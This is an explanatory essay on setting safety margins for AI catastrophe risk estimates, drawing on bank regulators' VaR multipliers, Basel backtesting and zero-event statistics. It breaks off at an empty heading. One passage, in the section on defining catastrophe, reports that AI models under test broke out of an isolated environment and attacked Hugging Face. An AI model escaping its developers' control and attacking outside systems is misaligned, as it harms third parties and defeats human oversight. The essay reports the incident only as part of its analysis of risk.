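# Safety margins for AI catastrophe risk estimates when no catastrophe has been observed

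## What does it mean to put a safety margin on a catastrophe estimate?

A safety margin is an allowance for being wrong. An engineer who calculates that a beam will carry ten tonnes may rate it for four. A toxicologist finds the dose that causes no visible harm in rats and sets the limit for people at a small fraction of it. Bank regulators have required banks to hold capital equal to a multiple of their own estimated trading losses. Each of them adjusts an uncertain estimate in the cautious direction by an amount chosen in advance.

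Governments have begun to ask the companies that build the most capable AI systems how they assess the risk of a catastrophe. A California law of 2025, SB 53, requires large developers to publish their approach, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks its signatories to model "systemic" risks with "state of the art" methods. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, found no consensus on what those methods are. Nobody can check the results of any method against past AI catastrophes, because there have been none. A safety margin seems a natural remedy, but whether it works depends on which quantity it is applied to and what kind of error it has to cover.

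### Risk and its tail

Safety engineers treat risk as having two parts. An international standard, ISO/IEC Guide 51, defines it as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, carry the definition over to AI: the likelihood of events that AI causes or makes worse, together with how bad the outcomes could be. A *risk model* is a procedure that turns assumptions and data into those two quantities. It lays out the steps that lead from a hazard to a harm, then puts numbers on them. (AI systems are also called models, which is unfortunate. A risk model is a way of calculating, never the AI itself.)

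The simplest way to combine a probability and a severity is to multiply them, which gives the expected loss. But this number hides how severe the loss could be. A one-in-ten chance of losing $10 million and a one-in-10,000 chance of losing $10 billion both have an expected loss of $1 million, yet a company could absorb the $10 million loss and would not survive the $10 billion one. *Tail risk* is the risk from outcomes that are very unlikely and very harmful. The name comes from the thin far end of a graph of possible losses.

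Two standard measures describe the tail. Take an invented company whose losses from accidents in any one year look like this:

| Loss in the year | Probability | Probability of a larger loss |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 90% | 10% |
| $10 million | 6% | 4% |
| $50 million | 3% | 1% |
| $200 million | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| $2 billion | 0.2% | 0% |

*Value-at-risk*, or VaR, is the threshold that losses should exceed only with a stated probability over a stated period. For a probability of 1%, the one-year VaR is $50 million, the loss beside the first entry down the last column that is no higher than 1%. *Expected shortfall* is the average loss in the worst stated fraction of cases. The bottom two rows make up the worst 1% of years, and their average loss is (0.8 × $200 million + 0.2 × $2 billion) ÷ 1.0, or $560 million.

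Expected shortfall is eleven times VaR for the same company. VaR marks where the tail begins and doesn't measure how far it extends. If the worst loss rises from $2 billion to $20 billion, VaR stays at $50 million, while expected shortfall rises to $4.16 billion. This makes expected shortfall more useful for catastrophes, but it is also more fragile. Of the original $560 million, $400 million comes from the bottom row, an event expected once in 500 years, and no company has 500 years of accident records to estimate that row from.

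### Bad luck, bad inputs, bad structure

Suppose an analyst estimates the yearly chance of a disastrous cyberattack by splitting it into three steps: attackers get in, stay hidden, and do severe damage. She gives each step a probability of 10% and multiplies the three probabilities to get 0.1%, or once in a thousand years.

She might be right and the attack might still happen next year, because events with a probability of 0.1% do occur. VaR and expected shortfall already deal with this kind of chance, since preparing for the worst 1% of years means deciding how much bad luck to prepare for.

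But nobody measured those 10% figures. If the true figure for each step is 20%, the answer is 0.8%; if it is 5%, the answer is 0.0125%. An error of a factor of two in every input, in the same direction, changes the result by a factor of eight. Touzet and colleagues use the term "estimation error" for the error that comes from inferring from too small a sample, and more data usually reduces it. Data on AI are scarce because the systems are new and outsiders have little access to them. Developers also produce these systems through an automated search over billions of numerical settings instead of designing them part by part, so there is no blueprint from which to work out how they will fail. Analysts therefore rely on expert judgement, and Jackson and colleagues warn that with inputs of this quality a small change in assumptions can produce a large change in the result.

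Multiplying the probabilities may also be wrong, because it is valid only if the steps are independent, meaning that success at one does not change the chance of success at the next. Most current AI risk models assume this, according to Jackson and colleagues, and the assumption is rarely justified, because an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably good at evading detection too. In the extreme case, where any attacker able to take the first step can take all three, the probability is 10% rather than 0.1%, so the estimate is wrong by a factor of a hundred even though every input is correct. Touzet and colleagues call the gap between a simplified model and reality "approximation error", and collecting more data does not close it. Their example is a risk model that gives every phishing attempt the same chance of success, regardless of earlier attempts, when attackers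 actually learn from their failures.

A risk model's structure can also be wrong because it leaves out a scenario. Suppose the analyst estimates a yearly probability of 0.1% but has missed a second route to the same disaster, with a yearly probability of 1%. The true total is about 1.1%, but tripling her estimate gives only 0.3%, because a safety factor scales up only the scenarios in the model. Several participants in the workshop behind Jackson and colleagues' paper thought such omissions were general across the field, and suggested that many current methods effectively give a lower bound on the risk.

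*Model error* is the gap between a risk model's estimate and the true risk that comes from wrong inputs, wrong structure or missing scenarios, rather than from chance. Analysts add a margin for model error on top of any allowance for bad luck because the table of losses may itself be wrong. This margin only pushes the estimate towards caution, although model error can make a risk look too large as easily as too small, so people will sometimes pay for protection they did not need. Most safety regulators accept that expense, but it is a reason not to enlarge the margin in response to every doubt.

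### Three times what?

A *safety multiplier* is a margin in the form of a fixed factor. The amount of caution in "a safety factor of three" is undefined until somebody says what to multiply.

If the company applies the safety factor to the losses, it assumes that accidents are as frequent as before but three times as costly. Every loss in the table triples, the probabilities stay the same, and expected shortfall rises from $560 million to $1.68 billion.

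If the factor of three is applied to the probability of the worst row instead, 0.2% becomes 0.6%. The loss in that row is still $2 billion, but the company now expects it once in about 167 years instead of once in 500. If the extra 0.4 percentage points are taken from the probability of a year without loss, expected shortfall rises to $1.28 billion, which is much less than triple its original value. Multiplying also fails for high probabilities, since three times 40% is 120%. The usual fix is to multiply the odds instead. A probability of 40% is odds of two to three, and tripling those gives odds of two to one, or a probability of 67%.

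AI developers and some AI rules use *capability thresholds*, levels of AI ability at which stronger safeguards become compulsory, rather than losses or probabilities. Adding a safety margin then means dividing the threshold by some factor. Suppose experts think an AI system becomes dangerous once it can complete on its own a hacking task that takes a skilled person 30 hours. With a margin of three, the safeguards become compulsory at 10 hours. This gives the developer more time, depending on how fast AI improves. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every six months, a factor of three adds about nine and a half months. How much safety the margin adds is unknown. Touzet and colleagues insist that a capability score is an input to a risk model, not its output. A system with a third of the ability may not pose a third of the risk.

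The last place to put a margin is the money held in reserve, which is where bank regulators put their multiplier. A company that must hold three times its VaR sets aside $150 million instead of $50 million. In this table, the chance that a year's loss exceeds the reserve is 1% with either sum, because the next larger loss is $200 million. With a smoother spread of losses, the extra money would lower that chance somewhat. But a reserve pays for harm after it has happened. It doesn't make the harm less likely, except by giving the company a reason to take care, and no payment can make up for some harms.

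### What counts as a catastrophe

Any of these margins requires a definition of catastrophe. The most usable legal definition is in SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI legislation, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to causing more than $1 billion in property damage or losses. Summaries often shorten this to "more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage", as Jackson and colleagues do. That version omits serious injuries, which can meet the threshold even if nobody dies, and the requirements that the risk be foreseeable and material and that the model contribute materially to the harm.

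The harm must, however, arise from a single incident, and the AI must have done one of the following in it:

- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

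For this purpose, a frontier model is a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The Act excludes lawful federal government activity and harm from information that was publicly available elsewhere in much the same form.

The conduct listed in this definition has very probably occurred, but without harm on the required scale. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI models under test had broken out of an isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. That looks like both an unsupervised cyberattack and an escape from control. California's attorney general has since sued. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the suit alleges a public nuisance and unfair competition. The article mentions no deaths, injuries or sum for damage.

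Warfare is the difficult case for the Act's definition of a catastrophe. Matthew Petti, in Reason's *AI is already killing people—and governments are to blame* (2026), objects that militaries already rely on AI software for surveillance and targeting. The resulting deaths could well exceed 50. But lawful American operations fall outside the Act, and a system that proposes targets for an officer to approve would not clearly be acting without human oversight, even if it ran on a frontier model. Someone who considers such deaths a catastrophe has a fair complaint against the definition, but has not shown that any event meets it.

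Even people who would have good reason to announce a first AI catastrophe have not done so. Stephen Casper, interviewed in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), co-wrote a study of how a major AI-enabled terrorist attack might happen, using cut-offs from laws like California's. He speaks of the first such attack as still to come. Big Technology's newsletter essay *Why Are We All Just Waiting For The Inevitable AI-Driven Catastrophe* is alarmed about the risk but also acknowledges that no AI-driven catastrophe has happened yet.

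This is good evidence about deaths but weaker evidence about money. Fifty people killed in one incident would be hard to overlook, but a billion dollars of damage from a cyberattack might go uncounted, or nobody might trace it to an AI. Jackson and colleagues note that estimates of damage differ widely between sources, and that public registers of software vulnerabilities typically do not record AI's role even where other sources confirm it. Official reports will not resolve this uncertainty soon, because developers file them confidentially, through a portal on the *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page of Cal OES, the governor's emergency office, and the Act calls for the first public summary, anonymised and aggregated, only from January 2027.

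So "never been observed" has a narrow meaning when applied to an AI catastrophe. As of autumn 2026, no publicly known single incident has involved both one of the listed kinds of conduct by a frontier model and harm above either threshold. AI systems have broken into computers and escaped their developers' control, and by Petti's account they have helped to kill people. The definition also sets no upper limit on harm, so it covers both fifty-one serious injuries and human extinction. A safety margin that would be ample for one may be meaningless for the other.

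An insurer who doubts a flood risk model can check it against flood records. Jackson and colleagues point out that AI has no equivalent records, and that waiting will not solve the problem. Nobody can validate a risk model without outcomes to compare it with, and the purpose of an AI catastrophe model is to help people prevent those outcomes. If a developer heeds a warning, adds safeguards and no disaster follows, the record looks the same as it would if the warning had been baseless. Choosing a safety margin is difficult for the same reason. To choose between a factor of three and a factor of thirty, a regulator would want to know how far off such estimates have been before, and only a catastrophe would provide the first direct measurement of that error.

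## How do bank regulators use a multiplier and backtesting?

Bank supervisors can check how wrong a bank's risk estimates are without waiting for a catastrophe, because traders make or lose money every working day. A single year supplies about 250 outcomes to compare with 250 estimates. In 1996 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a body of central banks and supervisors that writes standards for national authorities to adopt, used such comparisons in a rule on trading losses. Banks could calculate the capital they needed against these losses with their own risk models, but they had to multiply the result by at least three, and by more if their losses exceeded the estimates too often.

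### From a daily estimate to a capital requirement

The calculation starts with the bank's VaR for a probability of 1%, which bankers call the 99% VaR. For capital purposes, the Committee chose a period of ten trading days, as if a bank in trouble would need two weeks to sell its holdings. Banks nearly always worked with one-day figures. *The Cost of Conservatism* (Danielsson, Hartmann and de Vries, 1998) explains that banks could convert a one-day VaR to a ten-day VaR by multiplying it by the square root of ten, about 3.16.

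Barrieu and Scandolo (2013), in *Assessing Financial Model Risk*, give the formula for the next step. The requirement for ordinary market conditions is the larger of these amounts:

- today's ten-day VaR;
- the average ten-day VaR over the last 60 trading days, times a multiplier between 3 and 4.

The multiplied average is almost always larger, since today's VaR would have to be more than three times its recent level to overtake it.

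Suppose a bank's one-day VaR has been steady at $10 million. Its ten-day VaR is $31.6 million, so with a multiplier of three it must hold about $95 million, or 9.5 times the one-day loss it expects to exceed two or three times a year. Because the requirement uses a 60-day average of VaR, it doesn't swing with each day's trades, but it also reacts slowly. If VaR doubles overnight and stays there, the requirement will have risen by only half after 30 trading days.

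### Counting exceptions

Supervisors check the estimates by *backtesting*, which means comparing a risk model's past estimates with what happened. The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) describes the procedure. Each day the bank compares its one-day 99% VaR with its actual result, and a day when the loss exceeds the VaR is an *exception*. Once a quarter, supervisors look at the number of exceptions in the last twelve months, or roughly 250 trading days. An accurate model should produce two or three exceptions in that period.

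The Committee tests the one-day figure, although capital depends on the ten-day one, because traders change their positions so much in ten days that the result no longer reflects the portfolio the model assessed. Even a one-day result includes trades made since the previous evening, as well as fee income, which can hide a loss the model did not predict. The Committee therefore urged banks to also test the model against the profit or loss they would have had if they had kept the previous evening's positions unchanged.

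| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Addition | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 0 | 3.00 |
| 5 | Yellow | 0.40 | 3.40 |
| 6 | Yellow | 0.50 | 3.50 |
| 7 | Yellow | 0.65 | 3.65 |
| 8 | Yellow | 0.75 | 3.75 |
| 9 | Yellow | 0.85 | 3.85 |
| 10 or more | Red | 1.00 | 4.00 |

In the green zone, the multiplier does not increase. In the yellow zone, the supervisor presumes that it should increase unless the bank shows that its model is sound. Errors such as an overseas office misreporting its positions count against the bank. Sudden market turbulence that nearly every model would have missed may excuse it, since the Basel Committee said it did not want to punish bad luck. In the red zone, the increase is automatic in all but the most extraordinary circumstances, because an accurate model has only about a 0.03% chance of producing ten or more exceptions in a year.

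The additions are meant to bring a poor model back to the 99% standard. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest that the VaR covers only 98% of days. If results follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the 99% loss is about 1.14 times the 98% loss, and multiplying that ratio by the base multiplier of three gives roughly 3.4. The same calculation for six to ten exceptions gives 3.53, 3.65, 3.77, 3.88 and 3.99, and every published multiplier is within 0.03 of the calculated value. Real trading results have "fat tails", meaning that extreme losses are more frequent than the bell curve implies. The Committee says that this concern was an important factor in its choice of increments, but the published multipliers include little visible allowance for it.

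### Why three?

In the 1996 paper, the Committee gives reasons for the additions but not for the starting value of three. Novak (2010), in *A remark concerning value-at-risk*, explains that the multiplier makes up for assuming normally distributed results, which can lead a bank to badly underestimate its VaR. Danielsson and colleagues report the view that three was a somewhat arbitrary political compromise. G. Stahl made the mathematical case for it in a 1997 article in the magazine *Risk*.

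The argument supposes that a bank knows very little. It knows that its average result over a short period is about zero, and it knows the standard deviation of its results, which measures their typical spread. It does not know the shape of the distribution. How large could its 99% VaR be? Chebyshev's inequality, a theorem of 1867, supplies a limit. For any distribution with a finite variance (the square of the standard deviation), the probability of a result at least *k* standard deviations from the average, in either direction, is at most 1/*k*². If gains and losses are symmetric, at most half of that probability is on the loss side. Setting this half equal to 1% gives:

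1/(2*k*²) = 0.01, so *k* = √50 ≈ 7.07

The 99% loss can therefore be no more than 7.07 standard deviations. For a normal distribution it is 2.33, and 7.07 ÷ 2.33 is about three. A bank that wrongly assumed a normal distribution and then multiplied its VaR by three would hold roughly the true 99% VaR for the worst-case symmetric distribution with the same standard deviation, with no margin left over.

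In the worst-case distribution, the bank breaks even 98% of the time and otherwise gains or loses 7.07 standard deviations with equal probability. No real trading portfolio looks like that, and Danielsson and colleagues object that a factor designed for such extreme distributions ignores what people know about markets.

But symmetry is a generous assumption too. Without it, the whole probability of 1/*k*² could be on the loss side, so the limit becomes ten standard deviations and the ratio rises to 4.3. Barrieu and Scandolo set out this version. Cantelli's inequality, a sharper theorem about one side of a distribution, lowers the limit only to 9.95 standard deviations. The portfolio that reaches this limit gains a tenth of a standard deviation 99 times out of 100 and loses 9.95 standard deviations the other time. This is much closer to a real business, since the accounts of somebody who sells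 insurance against disasters might look like this. So symmetry is least plausible for the kind of risk in which rare, enormous losses matter.

In *A one-sided Vysochanskii-Petunin inequality with financial applications*, Mercadier and Strobel (2021) bring the ratio back down to 2.83 with a milder assumption, only that the distribution has a single peak. They tested their limit on the share returns of 1,748 companies, in more than ten million comparisons, and never found a 1% loss beyond it. But each comparison took the loss and the standard deviation from the same 60 or 260 days, so the result supports the assumption about shape but cannot show that a standard deviation measured this year will hold next year.

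The argument depends on that standard deviation being accurate. If the true figure is twice the measured one, the worst-case loss doubles, and a symmetric distribution needs a multiplier of about six. Stahl had a separate argument, also based on Chebyshev's inequality, for increases in variance that a bank fails to notice. Either problem alone might justify a factor of three, but a single factor of three does not cover a bank that has both.

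The variance must also be finite, and in a fat-tailed distribution it may not be. In such a distribution, the probability of a loss larger than *x* is roughly proportional to *x* to the power of −α for large *x*, where α is the *tail index*. Doubling *x* divides this probability by 16 if the index is four, but only by four if the index is two. Below two, the variance is infinite and Chebyshev's inequality gives no limit. Danielsson and Zhou (2017), in *Why risk is so hard to measure*, estimated the index for a large set of American shares and found an average of 3.31, with a range from 1.71 to 5.78. Most of the shares therefore have a finite variance, but perhaps not all.

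A factor of three comfortably covers the ordinary imprecision of a small sample. Danielsson and Zhou found that with 300 days of data, the 99% confidence range for a share's VaR runs on average from 0.65 to 1.49 times the estimate. A bank could tolerate an error of that size if its method were otherwise sound.

### What 250 days can detect

The Committee published its test's error rates. It calculated how often models whose VaR covers the required 99% of days, and models whose VaR covers fewer, would pass or fail at different cut-offs.

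| Reject the model at | Accurate model (99%) wrongly rejected | 98% model wrongly accepted | 97% model wrongly accepted | 95% model wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more exceptions | 10.8% | 43.9% | 12.8% | 0.5% |
| 7 or more exceptions | 1.4% | 76.4% | 37.5% | 3.1% |
| 10 or more exceptions | under 0.1% | 97.0% | 77.9% | 19.5% |

A model that covers only 97% of days passes a cut-off of seven exceptions 37.5% of the time, even though the bank's losses exceed its VaR three times as often as they should. If results are normally distributed, the VaR is about a fifth too low. A stricter cut-off catches more bad models but rejects more good ones, and no single cut-off keeps both error rates low. The Basel Committee gave this as its reason for using zones. Its current guidance, *MAR99 Guidance on use of the internal models approach*, lists the same error rates because the number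 of days and the method of counting have not changed.

The figures also assume that exceptions on different days are independent, but in real markets turbulent days tend to cluster. Statisticians have developed tests that consider the spacing of exceptions as well as their number. The Basel test uses only the number, so ten exceptions in a fortnight count the same as ten spread over a year.

The test is much better at detecting large errors. If a bank's VaR were only a third of what it should be, the multiplier would only just make up for the error. With normally distributed results, the bank would have about 55 exceptions a year and would reach the red zone, which starts at ten, in about nine weeks of trading. Supervisors will therefore learn of such an error quickly, as long as it shows up on ordinary bad days. AI developers have no comparable stream of daily outcomes for checking a catastrophe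 estimate.

Errors that appear only in extreme losses are another matter. The test is about losses that a bank expects two or three times a year, whereas the capital is for losses many times larger. Danielsson and colleagues show how far apart the two can be. They compared several methods on 500 random portfolios of seven American shares, using prices from 1993 to 1996, and counted how often losses exceeded the VaR in 1,000 days:

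| VaR level | Expected | Bell-curve method | Past returns used directly | Method fitted to the tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 52.45 | 43.24 | 43.14 |
| 99% | 10 | 16.28 | 7.66 | 8.19 |
| 99.95% | 0.5 | 3.55 | 0 | 0.59 |

The bell curve does best at the 95% level, but it has 63% too many exceptions at 99% and seven times too many at 99.95%. The 99% result is 16.28 exceptions in 1,000 days, or about four in the 250 days that Basel uses. An average portfolio in this experiment would therefore sit in the green zone, with a multiplier of three, even though its owner underestimated the frequency of a one-in-2,000-day loss by a factor of seven. These were simulated portfolios in a calm few years, and the exact factor would differ elsewhere. But the same problem can arise whenever a wrong distribution fits the available data well, because it may still fit badly where there are no data.

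Counting exceptions also ignores the size of each loss. A loss of 1.01 times the VaR and a loss of 20 times the VaR each count as one exception. The Committee told supervisors to worry more about the larger loss, but the additions to the multiplier do not depend on size.

### The crisis of 2007–2009 and the present rule

In 1996 the Basel Committee foresaw that even a good model would fail during a "major regime shift", when prices become more volatile and start to move together in new ways. A model fitted to the old conditions then produces a burst of exceptions. If volatility doubles while the VaR stays the same, the daily chance of an exception under a normal distribution rises from 1% to about 12%, and a bank reaches ten exceptions in roughly four months. The penalty then raises the bank's multiplier by a third, from three to four, although its risk has doubled.

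The financial crisis of 2007–2009 was a shift of this kind, and a common way of calculating VaR handled it poorly. In *historical simulation*, a bank applies the market movements of a past period to its current portfolio and reads off the 1% loss. Danielsson and Zhou cite a study by O'Brien and Szerszen in which 60% of the American banks examined used this method. It does not require a bell curve, but as Danielsson and colleagues had warned ten years before the crisis, it assigns zero probability to any loss worse than the worst one in the period. The rules allowed a period as short as one year, so a bank that chose a calm year could not learn from it how much it would lose in a panic.

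The Committee responded in 2009 by changing the estimate and leaving the minimum multiplier at three. Banks had to calculate a second figure, a *stressed VaR*, from a twelve-month period of serious financial stress, and add it to the ordinary one. In the formula that Mercadier and Strobel reproduce, each figure has its own 60-day average and multiplier of at least three. With both multipliers at three, a bank whose stressed VaR was twice its ordinary VaR saw its requirement rise from three times the ordinary VaR to nine times. Under the 1996 scale, exceptions could raise the requirement by at most a third.

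The Basel Committee has since replaced this arrangement. Its *MAR33 Internal models approach*, in the version dated January 2023, requires banks to calculate expected shortfall for the worst 2.5% of cases. Banks must base the estimate on the most severe twelve months in a record that goes back at least to 2007. For assets that are hard to sell, they must assume a holding period of up to 120 days instead of ten. They then multiply the 60-day average by 1.5, or by up to 2 if their backtesting results are poor. Supervisors can raise the multiplier further if they find fault with a bank's risk management. National authorities apply these rules on their own timetables.

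The fall in the multiplier from 3 to 1.5 is at least partly offset because the estimate now takes bad times into account. The move to expected shortfall does not offset it, because a 97.5% expected shortfall is nearly the same number as a 99% VaR, as Danielsson and Zhou point out. (For a normal distribution, both are about 2.3 standard deviations.) By Stahl's kind of reasoning, a multiplier of 1.5 would not be enough, since Barrieu and Scandolo's formula for the worst-case expected shortfall implies a ratio of about 2.7 at this level. The present rule therefore relies less on a factor that covers any error in the distribution's shape and more on the hope that the next crisis will resemble the worst year in the data.

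Backtesting has changed less than the rest of the framework. The Basel Committee's *MAR32 Internal models approach* sets a multiplier of 1.70 for five exceptions and 2.00 for ten or more, and renames the yellow zone "amber". In proportion to the base multiplier, these penalties are almost exactly those of 1996. Supervisors still count the days on which the loss exceeds a one-day 99% VaR calculated from current data, so they do not backtest the stressed expected shortfall that determines the capital. Under a new sanction, a trading desk with more than 12 exceptions at the 99% level in a year, or more than 30 at the 97.5% level, may no longer use the bank's model and must calculate its capital with a standard formula.

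### The reward for a low estimate

A bank that must hold capital in proportion to its own estimate has a reason to keep the estimate low. Danielsson and colleagues argued in 1998 that the rule might encourage banks to understate VaR as much as possible. A bank that replaced the bell curve with a more accurate method would tend to report a higher VaR, and would still have to multiply it by the same fixed factor of three as other banks. Good backtesting results could reduce its multiplier by at most one. Danielsson and colleagues proposed a lower fixed factor and a wider range of additions, to reward accuracy. The Committee has since halved the fixed factor, but the largest addition is still only a third of it.

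A rough calculation from the Committee's probabilities suggests that a bank could lower its expected capital requirement under the 1996 scale by understating its VaR. If a bank with normally distributed results and a true ten-day VaR of $100 million reports honestly, its expected requirement, averaged over the possible numbers of exceptions, is about $305 million. A model that covers only 98% of days would report a VaR of $88 million. The bank would have more exceptions, but 44% of the time it would still avoid any addition to its multiplier, and its expected requirement would fall to about $293 million. With a model that covers 95% of days, it would be $279 million.

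A bank that cheats therefore saves only a little capital, 4% in one case and 9% in the other, and only if the supervisor keeps accepting the model. The additions to the multiplier mostly work as the Committee intended. They work less well when losses have fat tails, because the 98% loss is then further below the 99% loss. With a tail index of four, the saving from the 98% model rises from 4% to 8%.

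Danielsson and Zhou found a more worrying incentive in the same feature. They calculated that, for a typical tail index of four, a bank can understate its VaR by at least 5% and still have the same 89% chance of a green result as an honest bank with an accurate model. The fatter the tails, the more it can understate. A bank that wants to understate its risk by a given amount without detection therefore does best to choose trades that seldom lose money but sometimes lose enormous amounts. This would give banks a reason to make trades that risk extreme losses, which the rule is intended to protect them from. The calculation shows what banks could gain, but it isn't evidence that any bank has done this.

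The remedies have drawbacks. With a tail index of three, extending the test from one year to four reduces the room for understatement from 6% to 2%, but the supervisor has to wait four years for the result. Danielsson and Zhou also consider testing the 90% VaR, with up to 30 exceptions allowed. That leaves little room for understatement and almost no advantage in fat tails, but the test uses days that occur every other week, which are even less like the losses the capital is meant to cover.

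The Basel Committee knew in 1996 that its test was weak, but preferred a clear framework, "though limited and imperfect", to one based purely on judgement or one with no incentives. This is a reasonable defence, within limits. A supervisor relying only on judgement has to out-argue a bank that understands its own model far better. Counting exceptions, and letting the count raise the bank's capital requirement, shifts the burden of persuasion to the bank, while the yellow zone leaves room for judgement when the count is ambiguous. Even Danielsson and colleagues wanted to keep the basic approach and change the numbers. But the defence assumes that exceptions will happen often enough for supervisors to count them.

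### When losses are too rare to count

Supervisors could learn somewhat more from the same 250 days by testing several VaR levels at once, as Kratz, Lok and McNeil (2016) propose in *Multinomial VaR Backtests*. If the levels are 97.5%, 98.125%, 98.75% and 99.375%, an accurate model should produce about 244 days with losses below all four levels and one or two days in each of the four bands above the lowest level. A statistical test then compares the actual counts with these. A model that predicts the right number of bad days but underestimates the size of the losses will have too many days in the top band, even if its count at a single level looks fine.

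In simulations, tests with four or more levels were much better than the usual count at a single level at rejecting models that misdescribe the losses. They also provide an indirect check on expected shortfall, because the average of the VaRs at these four levels is close to the 97.5% expected shortfall. The tests make better use of the data near the edge of the tail, but they add no data from further out, since even the highest level is a loss that a bank should expect to exceed once or twice a year.

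The current Basel rules also cover much rarer losses. Banks must hold capital against the risk that companies and other borrowers whose securities they trade will default, and must estimate that loss at the 99.9% level over one year. Losses would exceed an accurate model's estimate in one year out of a thousand, on average. The Basel Committee says in its chapter on internal models that standard backtesting cannot robustly validate such a model. Banks must rely more on stress tests, sensitivity analyses (changing the inputs to see how much the estimate changes), and scenarios that go beyond anything in the historical record.

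The requirement for default risk is the larger of the latest estimate and its average over twelve weeks, with no multiplier. The Committee therefore applies a multiplier only to the estimate that it can partly check. The stricter probability does not make up for the missing multiplier, because it allows for bad luck but not for model error.

The Committee instead restricts what a bank may assume. A bank may not put any borrower's yearly probability of default below 0.03%, even if its data support a lower figure. For market risks with too little price data to model, it must hold capital against a stress scenario, and if it cannot produce one that the supervisor accepts, it must use the largest possible loss. When an estimate is very low, a minimum like the 0.03% floor raises it much more than a multiplier does. If a bank estimates a probability of one in a million, tripling it gives three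 in a million, while the floor raises it to 300 in a million.

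## What does a record without a catastrophe tell us?

A bank's supervisor can learn something even from a year without exceptions, because an accurate model should have produced a few. Going a few years without an AI catastrophe is much less informative, because nearly everybody expected that. Even a pessimistic risk model may predict no catastrophe in most years. The record still rules out some very high risks, and a short calculation shows which.

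### The rule of three

Suppose an event has the same probability *p* in each of *n* trials, and the trials are independent. The chance of getting through all of them without the event is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians exclude any value of *p* that would make such a clean record less than 5% likely. The largest value they cannot exclude is the one for which

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −2.996. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which is called the *rule of three*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who had not yet had a disastrous complication with a procedure. After 100 operations without a death, a surgeon can exclude only a risk above 3%. The approximation works for *n* above about 30. For smaller *n*, one has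 to solve the exact equation.

The rule gives the highest risk compatible with the record, not a best estimate, and combining several such bounds can greatly overstate the risk. Suppose testers look for 20 kinds of failure in 3,000 trials and find none. The bound for each kind is 0.1%, and adding them up gives 2%. But the trials contain no failure of any kind, so the bound on the total is also 0.1%. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that pessimism compounds this way when analysts combine probabilities.

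For AI, the release of OpenAI's GPT-4 in March 2023 is a convenient starting point. In the 3.57 years from then until early October 2026, there was no publicly known catastrophe that meets California's definition. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 ÷ 3.57, or 0.84 catastrophes a year. The exact equation is better for so few years, and it gives an upper bound on the yearly probability of 1 − 0.05^(1/3.57), or 57%. A regulator can't use this record to tell whether the yearly risk is 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000, because both are far below that bound. Counting from January 2016 would lower the bound to 24%, but it would include years when AI systems were far less capable.

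The same arithmetic applies to tests, which developers can run many times in a year. In *red-teaming*, testers deliberately try to make an AI system do something harmful. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that a system with no harmful output in 520 attempts could still have a harm rate as high as 0.57%, or one in 174. With 2,100 attempts, the largest set of tests it reviews, the bound is one in 701. A system that produces harm once in 1,000 attempts would get a perfect score on the 520-attempt test 59% of the time. Ruling out that rate takes about 3,000 attempts without harm, which is practical when each attempt is a chatbot's answer but not when each is a year.

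### A backtest with no events

We can estimate how often a bad catastrophe model would pass a backtest even when there are no catastrophes to count. Suppose the model gives a probability of 1 in 1,000 a year and the true probability is 1 in 100. The table shows how likely a record without a catastrophe is at each of these rates and at a higher one.

| Yearly probability | 3.57 years | 10 years | 100 years | 1,000 years |
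|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.6% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% |
| 1 in 100 | 96.5% | 90.4% | 36.6% | 0.004% |
| 1 in 10 | 68.7% | 34.9% | 0.003% | almost zero |

The probability of ten years without a catastrophe is 99.0% if the model is right and 90.4% if it understates the risk by a factor of ten. A supervisor who rejected the model after any catastrophe in those ten years would therefore miss the tenfold error about nine times out of ten. The Basel test, which has 250 outcomes a year, almost never misses a fivefold error.

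Ten years without a catastrophe should also barely change how likely someone thinks each rate is. If she initially thought the two rates equally likely, she should now give the lower one a probability of 52%. At least one catastrophe in the same ten years would be much stronger evidence, and should reduce her probability for the lower rate from 50% to about 9%.

Ruling out a risk above 1 in 1,000 a year at the usual 95% confidence level takes about 3,000 years without a catastrophe. A record that long is likely only if the true risk is well below 1 in 1,000 a year. If the risk were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of going 3,000 years without a catastrophe would be only 5%. If it were 1 in 10,000, the chance would be 74%.

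Engineers usually shorten such a wait by testing many copies at once. A thousand systems running for three years make 3,000 system-years, and if none causes a catastrophe, each has a yearly risk below 1 in 1,000. But a thousand systems that each had a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 would cause one catastrophe a year on average. To keep their total yearly risk below 1 in 1,000, each must have a risk below one in a million. Confirming this takes three million system-years, which for a thousand systems is 3,000 calendar years again. Pooling therefore doesn't shorten the wait for a government concerned with the total risk, although it does for someone assessing a single system.

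### Software that must almost never fail

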